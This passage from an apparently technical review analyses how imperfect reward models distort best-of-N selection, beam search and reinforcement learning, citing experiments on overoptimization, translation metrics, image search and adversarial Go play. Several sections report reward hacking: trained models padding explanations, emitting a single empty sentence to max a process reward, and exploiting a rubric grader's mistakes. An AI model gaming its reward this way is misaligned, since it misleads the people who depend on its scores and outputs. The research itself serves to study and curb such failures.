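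Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in practice. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to score 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normal. This suggests that the errors are not heavy-tailed, since heavy-tailed errors would usually make the scores heavy-tailed too, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment did not measure the errors themselves. They think it likely that the errors of real reward models depend on quality, which would violate the other assumption.

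Even without heavy tails, scoring more candidates can lower quality if the errors favor worse outputs. If quality and error are both normal but correlated, expected quality is still proportional to the score, and only the factor changes. With the example's standard deviations of 1 for quality and 2 for error, the factor is negative when the correlation is below −0.5, so adding candidates lowers expected quality from the start.

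In experiments, quality commonly rises and then falls as more candidates are scored, which requires the guide's errors to behave differently at high scores. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the guide's training data, the guide may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping. Answers that long seldom appear in a small set of candidates but often appear in a large one.

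### The critical beam width

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* uses extreme-value statistics to derive a limit on beam-search width. In its model, the search selects one of *n* candidates, exactly one of which is correct. The correct candidate's true quality exceeds the others' by Δ, and every score includes independent normal noise with standard deviation σ.

The correct candidate gets a single draw of noise, while the wrong ones get *n* − 1 draws. The highest of these averages about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). On average, the best wrong score therefore catches up with the correct candidate's score when this quantity equals Δ, which happens at

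n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

candidates. In the experiments, a beam of width *k* generates *k* continuations for each of its *k* partial solutions, or *k*² candidates in total, so the critical width is the square root of n̂, rounded down.

The limit depends only on the ratio Δ/σ and rises steeply with it. A ratio of 1 gives a limit of n̂ = 2.6 candidates and a critical width of 1, so the search should not select. A ratio of 2 gives a limit of 8.4 candidates and a critical width of 2. Halving the noise then raises the ratio to 4, the limit to almost 3,000 candidates and the critical width to 54.

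The paper predicts that search beyond this limit will do harm, but the model doesn't imply this. With 16 candidates and a ratio of 1, far beyond the limit of 2.6, the correct candidate still gets the highest score about 26 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a random pick. When the noise is independent and equal in size across candidates, choosing the highest score never does worse than choosing at random.

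In this model, the chance of success shrinks as *n* grows only because every added candidate is wrong. A real generator also adds correct candidates, which can also score high by chance. If each candidate has a 30 percent chance of being correct and the ratio is still 1, taking the best of 16 raises accuracy from 30 to about 70 percent. The paper acknowledges that allowing only one correct candidate makes its limit conservative. The formula is most relevant to steps where the generator very rarely proposes the right continuation.

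The experiments tested beam widths from 1 to 4 and two guides on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One guide was perplexity, which is lower, and counts as better, when the generator assigns its own text a higher probability. The other was the process reward model that the paper uses with all three generators. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
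|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Replacing the guide made a useless or harmful search useful, with the generator and the algorithm unchanged. The perplexity scores were often too close to support a choice. When Mistral answered biology questions, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44 percent of 2,770 selections. In one of these selections, a wrong answer beat the right one by 0.009.

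The evidence for harm is weaker. The declines for Llama and Mistral are only about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors if we treat the runs as independent. If the declines are real, noise alone does not explain them, so perplexity must have favored wrong steps.

The results also do not show what the critical width is. The researchers did not measure Δ or σ, and with the process reward model all three generators did best at width 4, the widest setting tested. At that width, one subject with one random seed took about a week on one GPU.

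### Guided search against repeated sampling

When an exact check picks the answer, more candidates can only help best-of-*N*, but a beam search can still lose correct answers to pruning.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) measures this loss. It compares beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes independent attempts without a guide. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and the problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The guides were outcome value models and process reward models. Each was trained from a copy of its generator, so the guides were not small.

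The search generated eight continuations for every partial solution it kept. Yu and colleagues compared the two methods at equal numbers of finished solutions and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

With one finished solution, search guided by a process reward model beat repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K. With 16 solutions, it was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. The reversal came sooner on MATH, where repeated sampling overtook search guided by an outcome value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

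The table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath and by difficulty level. In the last two rows, the training data for both the generator and the guide excluded the tested level.

| Problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
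| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guidance therefore helped least, and did the most harm, on hard and unfamiliar problems, where a developer would most want it. The comparison gives each method the same number of finished solutions, which favors the search because it writes about eight times as much text per solution. Some of the search's early lead comes from that extra text, and its later deficit would be larger if both methods wrote the same amount.

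To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that generated 64 candidates per step and kept eight. They had the generator finish each candidate 16 times (four times on GSM8K) and called the candidate valid if any ending was correct. If no valid candidate appeared at some step, they attributed the failure to the generator. If valid candidates appeared but the guide ranked none of them in the top eight, they attributed it to selection. By this standard, selection caused between 77 and 89 percent of the failures. They analyzed only outcome value models this way.

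This standard probably overstates the share of failures caused by guide error. A partial solution with a 1 in 16 chance of success has a 64 percent chance of passing as valid, but a guide that ranks it below better prospects has made no mistake. Keeping it would usually not have solved the problem.

A separate test of the first step gave more direct evidence that the guide was the bottleneck. As the number of candidates rose to 256, more problems had at least one valid candidate. But the share of problems for which the guide kept a valid candidate rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

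Coverage also falls when a search loses diversity. The finished solutions of a beam search often share the same few openings, so an early mistake can spoil all of them, while independent attempts fail in different ways. This hurts a user who can check solutions exactly. But a user who needs the guide to pick one answer cares about the quality of that answer, and would be well served by 32 near-copies of a correct solution. The experiment does not show which method would give such a user the better answer.

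Both generators are also older models with 7 billion parameters, which produce correct steps much less often than current models do. Yu and colleagues did not test larger guides or more training data, and they suspect that noisy labels held back their process reward models. But Snell, Lee and colleagues had already found a similar crossover in 2024, when beam search with a process reward model beat best-of-*N* at small budgets and often fell behind it at large ones.

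### Overoptimization in best-of-N

Researchers call the decline that results from selecting too hard on a flawed score overoptimization. Gao and colleagues did the standard experiment on it, with a reward model of 6 billion parameters standing in for human judgement. They trained guides of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences, let each guide choose the best of *N* outputs, and had the large model score the choices. Quality rose and then fell, following

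d × (α − βd),

where *d* is the square root of log N − (N − 1)/N, a measure of how far selection has moved the outputs from the generator's usual ones. It grows slowly, from 1.9 for 100 candidates to 3.2 for 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the guide, and quality peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then held up to 60,000. They link α mainly to ordinary noise and β to failures on outputs unlike the training data. Larger guides had a smaller β and so declined less.

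More training data also raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit for a guide trained on *M* comparisons between pairs of outputs. These comparisons involve at most 2*M* different outputs, and in their model the guide knows nothing about any other. If a fraction *p* of all outputs is relevant to a given prompt, the guide knows about 2*pM* relevant ones on average, and the best of these sets the limit. With normally distributed quality, selection can improve on the average output by at most

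q × √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Adding candidates cannot improve the result once their number passes a limit roughly proportional to *pM*. If the guide's scores equalled the expected quality given its data, results would level off at this limit instead of getting worse. The theory therefore explains why results stop improving, but not why they get worse.

In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied *M* comparisons, between 600 and 300,000, to guides of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The guides then chose among up to 8,192 outputs of a 4-billion-parameter generator. The peak improvement was nearly linear in √(log *M*), with the line explaining 99 percent of the variation for the smallest guide. A line in log *M* fitted almost as well for that guide, but growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* clearly did not fit. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log *M*) grows by a factor of only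 1.4.

### When best-of-N is close to optimal

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked how well any selection method can do with a flawed guide. They measure the guide's error by ε², its mean squared error over the generator's outputs. They compare each method with a target distribution that favors good outputs, such as the generator restricted to correct answers. Coverage has a different meaning here than in the beam search experiment. The coverage coefficient *C* is the ratio of an output's probability under the target to its probability under the generator, averaged over outputs drawn from the target. If the generator is correct a tenth of the time, restricting it to correct answers makes each of them ten times as likely, so *C* = 10.

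For true rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that best-of-*N* falls short of the target's average reward by at most about

C log(1/ε) / N + ε√N,

apart from constant factors, once *N* is large enough. The first term is the risk that no candidate is good enough, which shrinks as *N* grows. The second is the damage from the guide's errors. Best-of-*N* cannot make any output more than *N* times as likely as it was, so the mean squared error over the chosen outputs is at most Nε², and the average error is at most ε√N. With ε = 0.05, this is 0.5 for 100 candidates, and it reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, at 400.

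The bound is loose for most guides, but rare, large errors can make it nearly exact. Suppose a guide is perfect except that it overrates one output in 100 by 0.5. Its mean squared error is 0.0025, which again gives ε = 0.05, an error few developers would worry about. But a set of 100 candidates has a 63 percent chance of including at least one overrated output.

Best-of-*N* is close to optimal if no output is vastly more likely under the target than under the generator. Tasks with right and wrong answers meet this condition if the generator succeeds reasonably often, because the target raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, C. The right number of candidates is then about C log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable chance that none is correct. For a success rate of 10 percent, C is 10, so about 46 candidates are enough to include a correct answer 99 percent of the time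 (ε = 0.01). Adding more barely improves those odds and gives the guide more chances to be wrong.

The right *N* depends on how often the generator solves the problem, and a developer seldom knows that rate for a new problem. By the same formula, *N* should be about 5 for a problem that the generator solves nine times in ten, and about 460 for one that it solves once in a hundred.

For graded rewards, choosing *N* well may not be enough to match the best possible method. The target may concentrate on a few excellent outputs, so that the largest increase in probability is enormous even though *C* is moderate. Huang and colleagues show that, for every *N*, there is such a case in which best-of-*N* loses about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method loses only about ε. With ε = 0.01, these losses are about 0.05 and 0.01, before constant factors.

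### Pessimistic selection

The weakness of best-of-*N* is that a single number controls both how many candidates the procedure considers and how far it trusts extreme scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which aims to return each output *y* with probability

π(*y*) × max(0, (V̂(*y*) − λ) / β).

The developer sets β, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program estimates λ from *N* candidates. It then goes through candidates one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to the second factor, and returns the first one it accepts.

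Suppose 10 percent of the generator's outputs are correct and score 0.8, 1 percent are overrated (wrong but scored 1), and the rest are wrong and score 0. Best-of-*N* returns an overrated output 63 percent of the time with 100 candidates and almost always with 1,000. With β = 0.05, λ is about 0.36. The pessimistic method then returns a correct output about 87 percent of the time and an overrated one about 13 percent of the time, and drawing more candidates does not change these rates.

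The drawback is that the method treats deserved high scores the same way. If the rare outputs with a score of 1 had been the only correct ones, it would still have returned them only 13 percent of the time. A smaller β gives more weight to high scores, and as β approaches 0 the method returns only the highest-scored outputs, like best-of-*N* with an unlimited number of candidates.

For any β and a large enough *N*, the shortfall is at most about ε√C + βC + ε²/β. With β = ε/√C, all three terms equal ε√C, which matches the limit Huang and colleagues prove for every method. The right β depends on ε and C, which the developer does not know, but a poor choice does not become more harmful as the number of candidates grows.

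The experiments used up to 8,192 candidates per problem. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy, in percent, compared with the generator alone for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The margins of error are about 1.

| Guide | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
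| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism made a clear difference only with the weakest guide, where it prevented a loss but produced almost no gain. The comparison also favors pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but did not tune *N* for best-of-*N*. Many of the differences on the other tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because all the tasks had right and wrong answers, and their theory predicts that best-of-*N* with a well-chosen *N* is nearly optimal for such tasks.

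Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative because it holds back all high-scoring outputs equally, whether or not the guide is likely to be wrong about them. They instead lower the scores of outputs that look unfamiliar. They train a small network on typical outputs to predict the guide's internal activity. When its predictions are poor, the output is probably unlike those the guide can judge, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score. They then select the output with the highest adjusted score. Unlike dividing every score by the same number, this adjustment can change which candidate is selected.

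The penalty was tested with a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and OASST, the weakest guide in the table. On GSM8K, accuracy with ordinary best-of-*N* peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent with 512 candidates.

On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, best-of-*N* dropped from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent. Adding the penalty raised the final figure to 11.0 percent, but using the guide's score was still worse than ignoring it and choosing the most familiar output, which gave 22.1 percent. Some of the improvement from the penalty may have little to do with reasoning, because the penalty also favors answers in the expected format.

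## Do the guide's errors push outputs toward its blind spots?

Choosing outputs by a guide's score makes overrated outputs more common if they tend to have higher scores. They usually do, because overestimation raises a score, but not when their true quality is lower by as much as the guide overrates them. The quality of the chosen outputs falls only if higher-scoring outputs tend to be worse.

### How fast error and quality change

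Let r(*y*) be the true quality of an output *y* and e(*y*) the guide's error, so the guide's score is s(*y*) = r(*y*) + e(*y*). A simple model of selection reweights the generator's probabilities:

π(*y*) × exp(λ × s(*y*)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 this is the generator itself. Raising λ shifts probability toward high scores, much as raising *N* does in best-of-*N*.

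Let f(*y*) be any numerical property of an output, such as its length. Its average is the sum of f(*y*) × π(*y*) × exp(λ × s(*y*)) over all outputs, divided by Z, which is the same sum without f(*y*). Differentiating with respect to λ multiplies every term of both sums by s(*y*). The quotient rule then gives the rate of change of the average:

average of (f × s) − (average of f) × (average of s) = Cov(f, s).

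This is the covariance of *f* and *s*, which is positive if the two tend to be high together. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Since s = r + e, putting *e* and then *r* in place of *f* gives

rate of change of the average error = Var(e) + Cov(e, r),

rate of change of the average quality = Var(r) + Cov(e, r).

If the errors are unrelated to quality, the covariance is zero and both averages rise, so outputs get better while also shifting toward what the guide overrates. With the standard deviations from the best-of-100 example, 1 for quality and 2 for error, the average error rises four times as fast as the average quality.

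Quality falls if Cov(e, r) is below −Var(r), which means that the guide overrates bad outputs strongly enough to reverse the ranking. This can happen only if the errors vary more than quality does, because a covariance cannot be lower than minus the product of the two standard deviations. For example, if quality has a standard deviation of 1, the errors have a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.6, the covariance is −1.2. Average error then rises at a rate of 2.8, and average quality falls at a rate of 0.2. Error and quality can never both fall, because their rates of change add up to the variance of the score.

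The variances and the covariance are computed over the reweighted outputs, so they can change as λ grows. Among ordinary outputs, most differences in score may reflect real differences in quality. Once selection has removed the bad outputs, the remaining differences in score may be mostly error, and quality can then fall after rising at first.

### Two kinds of blind spot

The same rule applies to any feature of the text if we let *f* be 1 for outputs that have the feature and 0 for outputs that don't. The feature becomes more common if outputs with it score higher on average than outputs without it.

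An overrated feature therefore becomes more common in the outputs. Suppose one solution in ten ends with a paragraph that claims to double-check the result, and the guide adds one point for it whether or not the check is real. If these solutions otherwise score the same as the rest, their share rises from 10 percent to 45 percent at λ = 2 and 86 percent at λ = 4. The share depends only on the score, so it would be the same whether the paragraph was harmless or usually hid a mistake.

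Other features are blind spots because they don't affect the score at all. Suppose a guide scores translations only on fluency, and 5 percent of the generator's translations contain a wrong date. If wrong dates are equally common in fluent and clumsy translations, their share stays at 5 percent however strongly the guide selects. The guide overrates these translations because it deducts nothing for the date. But the wrong date lowers their quality by exactly as much as the guide overrates them, so Cov(e, r) = −Var(e) and selection doesn't change the average error.

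A feature that the guide cannot detect can still become more common if it correlates with one that the guide favors. Suppose half the translations are fluent, and wrong dates occur in 8 percent of the fluent ones and 2 percent of the rest. Selecting for fluency then raises the share of translations with wrong dates from 5 percent to at most 8 percent. If the two rates were swapped, the same selection would lower the share toward 2 percent, even though the guide cannot detect wrong dates.

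A high rate of some error among the selected outputs is therefore not enough to show drift, because the error may be just as common in the outputs the guide rejected.

### Errors in translation

Machine translation provided an early test because researchers in the field use learned metrics both to grade translations and to choose among them. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, studied COMET, a neural metric trained to predict human ratings. They had a model write 100 translations of each of about 2,000 test sentences, working between German and English. They then used COMET to score each translation against the other 99 and chose the one with the highest average score.

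In translations chosen with two versions of COMET, 7.2 and 16.6 percent of the numbers were wrong, compared with 4.4 and 4.6 percent for BLEU and chrF++, two older metrics that count matching words or characters. One translation chosen with COMET gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band. Translations chosen with COMET also had more misspelled names in most comparisons.

Amrhein and Sennrich then altered correct translations to measure how much COMET penalised each kind of mistake. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average and changing a name by 0.068, compared with 0.232 for an ordinary noun. Numbers are therefore close to the second kind of blind spot, a feature with almost no effect on the score.

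The experiment gives no error rate for the 100 translations before selection, so it doesn't establish that COMET made wrong numbers more common. A translation with an unusual number matches fewer of the others word for word, so BLEU and chrF++ probably remove some of these errors, while COMET may just have left them in. Retraining COMET with about 61,000 examples of altered numbers and names, added to 640,000 ordinary ones, reduced the errors. For translations into German, though, selecting with the retrained version still produced more errors than selecting with chrF++.

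Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each passage and used each of several metrics to choose one. They collected professional-style error annotations from human raters for 400 passages in each of six language pairs. The raters generally found translations chosen with a single neural metric no better than those from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. In four combinations of metric and language pair, they found the chosen translations significantly worse than the greedy ones.

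Accuracy got worse for most language pairs, while fluency often improved. In Chinese user reviews translated into English, selecting translations with the metric MetricX raised the average inaccuracy penalty from 1.23 to 2.36 and lowered the penalty for poor fluency from 0.51 to 0.22. But in English reviews translated into German, the inaccuracy penalty fell from 2.32 to 0.89.

In one source sentence, a seller replies that an order has not shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and another metric, XCOMET-XXL, selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Two other metrics scored this translation lower than the greedy one.

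Evaluating with a different metric did not reliably expose the problem. The raters considered the translations chosen by MetricX-QE worse than those from greedy decoding, but six other neural metrics scored them higher. These metrics evidently share some errors but not all of them, since choosing by average rank across a group of metrics gave the best translations in five of the six language pairs.

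This comparison also mixes the effect of sampling with the effect of the metric's choice. Greedy decoding avoids the unlikely words that random sampling sometimes produces, so part of the loss in accuracy may come from sampling. Comparing the metric's choice with a randomly chosen sample would separate the two effects.

### Image search with different guides

Experiments with images include the missing comparison. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, and the same noise always gives the same picture if the procedure adds no further randomness. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) searched for good starting noise. For each of 200 prompts, they had a compute budget of about 96 pictures from FLUX.1-dev and kept the picture with the highest score.

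They used three guides. The aesthetic score predicts how people rate a picture's visual quality and ignores the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt. ImageReward predicts people's overall preferences. In a fourth setting, they chose the picture with the best average rank on all three. In the table, each row is a way of choosing pictures and each column is a way of scoring the result. The last column is a grade out of 100 from a language model that was not used in the search.

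| Guide | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language model's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting pictures for their aesthetic score slightly reduced their match with the prompt, and vice versa. Both losses were only 2 to 3 percent and could partly be due to chance, although two other search methods produced losses in the same direction. Ma and colleagues suggest that the aesthetic score favors highly stylised pictures, which often depart from the prompt. If so, the match with the prompt falls because the score doesn't measure it and rewards a style that tends to reduce it.

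The language model's grade rose with every guide, so the drift didn't make the pictures worse overall. The harm was clearer on a second set of prompts, which tested whether objects had the requested properties. Selecting by aesthetic score lowered the score for correct textures from 0.63 to 0.58, while selecting by ImageReward raised it to 0.74. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) found a similar difference between these two guides with another type of image generator, with texture scores of 0.58 and 0.74.

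Ma and colleagues also found a blind spot for variety. When they used a classifier's confidence to select pictures of a given category, the pictures became less varied as the search budget grew. A guide that scores one output at a time doesn't measure how varied the outputs are, and selection reduces variety whenever the highest scores go to similar outputs.

### Training against rewards with known flaws

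Researchers can measure a guide's errors exactly only if they can compute the true quality of the outputs it scores. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task that allows this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They used access rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter language model had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. A program can find every minimal set of features that settles the decision, so it can compute how many of the relevant features an explanation cites and how many needless ones it includes.

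They introduced seven kinds of flaw into this exact reward and trained the model on each version for 150 steps. Unlike search, training changes the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The model started with a true reward of 0.731 on rules held out from training. The table gives the final true reward and the average number of features cited in the first and last 20 steps, with two values where there were two runs.

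| Flaw in the reward | Final true reward | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.838; 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9; 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667; 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5; 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Counts relevant features but ignores needless ones | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Checks only whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
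| Misreads each feature 5 percent of the time | 0.821 | 4.7 to 3.8 |
| Misreads each feature 15 percent of the time | 0.678; 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3; 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Misreads each feature 30 percent of the time | 0.641 | 5.1 to 4.5 |
| Uses an outdated set of rules | 0.875; 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3; 4.1 to 4.5 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.844; 0.806 | 6.2 to 4.2; 4.0 to 5.4 |
| Relies on a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

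The model learned to pad its explanations under the two rewards that ignore needless features. The padding spread because explanations with more features are more likely to include the ones that count, and adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient. In one explanation, the model cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. In the first of these runs, the flawed reward averaged 0.940 on the test rules, while the true reward was 0.667.

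With 15 or 30 percent random misreading, the true reward ended about as low as with padding. But the number of cited features fell in two of these three runs and rose only slightly in the third, from 3.9 to 4.5. A drop in quality is therefore poor evidence of drift, and changes in the text are much better evidence. Arunkumar and colleagues say that noise dilutes the learning signal. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a diluted signal should slow improvement, and at these noise levels the model ended below its starting point.

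The reward that checked only the decision soon gave almost every explanation the same score. A score with no variance has no covariance with anything, so it cannot favor one explanation over another, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The last three flaws in the table changed the size of the reward but mostly preserved the ranking of explanations. They did little harm, although one run with merged features lost slightly more than the researchers had predicted.

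When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and a second model, they found drift in the same direction but a smaller loss of true reward. The reward for sufficiency led to more cited features in every run. The true reward was lower than with the exact reward in all ten runs, clearly so in seven, but the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

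### Process reward models: padding and empty answers

Different process reward models can push the same generator in opposite directions. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. In separate runs, the reward came from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork process reward model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen one.

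With the Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 as the solutions became elaborate, but accuracy never exceeded about 4 percent. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for about 43 percent of the gain. The low accuracy suggests that most of the rest did not come from correct reasoning either.

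With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator answered every problem with a single sentence stating that it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen model penalizes mistakes but not a lack of progress, and this sentence contains no mistake.

How a developer combines the scores of individual steps also matters. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) tested the same Qwen model on correct solutions to grade-school problems, searching for edits that made the final answer wrong but raised the score. They found 44 such edits based on padding when a solution's score was the average of its step scores, and one when it was the lowest step score. The largest of the 44 raised the score by 0.294.

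A short calculation explains the difference. Adding *m* steps with an average score of *u* to a solution of *k* steps with an average of *v* changes the overall average by

m(u − v) / (k + m).

For example, adding four confident but empty steps that each score 0.95 raises a four-step solution's mean score from 0.7 to 0.825. Adding steps cannot raise the solution's lowest step score.

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score reverses the incentive, because every extra step is another chance to lower the score, so the safest solution is very short. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score when they trained against the Qwen model, which helps explain why the generator stopped after one harmless sentence.

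Both of these tests apply more pressure than ordinary search does. Shihab and Afrin constructed their edits to fool the guide, so the edits show that the blind spot exists but not how often a search would reach it. Training can make a rare behaviour common, but best-of-*N* can make an output at most *N* times as likely. The search experiments on mathematics in the previous section measured accuracy or the share of solved problems, not which features of the text became more common.

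*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) also found that training on process reward scores raised those scores while results on an exact check stayed flat. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems. Many of the misjudged solutions were correct but scored low, so selection would discard them.

### Missing penalties and shared errors

A reward can also cause drift when it lists what an answer should contain but little of what it should avoid. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a list of criteria, and a second language model decided which of them the answer met. A panel of three stronger models checked these decisions but played no part in the training.

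With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose during training from 39 to 65 percent for medicine and from 63 to 75 percent for science. The answers increasingly gained points by exploiting the grader's mistakes. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

Some drift remained even with the better grader. When the panel compared the medical answers without the list of criteria, it rated the trained model 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90 percent of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted content. Longer answers satisfied more criteria but also contained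 more false claims. The three panel members are language models and may have their own biases, but they all agreed on the direction of these changes.

Both graders also made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. For example, both often accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Replacing a grader with a similar one may therefore reduce the drift without changing its direction.

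Other errors are specific to a model. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of a good answer and a version altered to exploit typical weaknesses. Overall, the models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 percent of pairs. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, one model preferred the good answer only 21 percent of the time and another 40 percent. A model that ignored such expressions would choose the good answer about half the time, so the model at 21 percent favors unjustified confidence, and selecting outputs with it would make unjustified confidence more common.

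### What an opponent can find

An opponent can exploit blind spots even in Go programs that play better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a leading program. The adversary played poor Go by normal standards, but it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search. Its main strategy led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, whose safety the program evaluated incorrectly. Giving KataGo more search reduced the adversary's success but did not eliminate it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on such positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different network design. New adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations of the same strategy.

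An opponent learns which positions the program misjudges and steers every game toward them. Ordinary search reaches a blind spot only if the generator proposes an output there and the guide scores it highly. If one output in a million falls in a blind spot, best-of-100 will encounter it about once in 10,000 problems, while an opponent who knows about it can use it every time. The results from Go therefore show that very strong systems can still make serious errors, but not how often ordinary search will run into them. The difference between ordinary search and an opponent shrinks if a user can influence the generator's input, for example by submitting a document designed to produce high-scoring but wrong answers.

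### Systematic drift or chance

A guide's errors cause systematic drift if they correlate with recognisable features, such as length, confidence or wrong numbers. If each text instead had its own fixed, arbitrary error, selection would still favor texts with large positive errors, and the average error of the selected texts would rise. But these texts would have nothing else in common, so the errors would not make any feature more common.

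A direct test would compare the outputs a guide selects with all the candidates it chose from. A generator could write 100 solutions to each of 1,000 problems, and the guide could select one per problem. If 5 percent of the candidates have some feature, chance alone will typically move its share among the selected solutions by about 0.7 percentage points, so a rise to 8 percent would be hard to attribute to chance. An experimenter who checks many features will find a few large shifts by luck, and would need to confirm any shift on a second set of problems.

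Repeating the test with another guide, trained by the same method on different data, would help to identify the cause of the drift. If the same features become more common again, the method or the kind of data is probably responsible. If different features become more common, the errors are specific to each guide, and averaging several guides should cancel much of the drift.

A feature can also spread because good outputs have it more often. The covariance of a feature with the score is the sum of its covariance with quality and its covariance with the error, and only the second part comes from the guide's errors. On problems with known answers, an experimenter can separate the two by measuring how often correct candidates have the feature. Suppose 10 percent of all solutions and 20 percent of the correct ones end by double-checking the result. Selecting only for correctness could then raise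 the share to 20 percent at most. If 60 percent of the solutions the guide selects end this way, its errors must account for most of the increase.

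## Does a stronger generator make a weak guide safer or less useful?

If developers replace a generator but keep the old guide, the guide may do less harm, less good or both, depending on how the new generator's outputs differ from the old one's.

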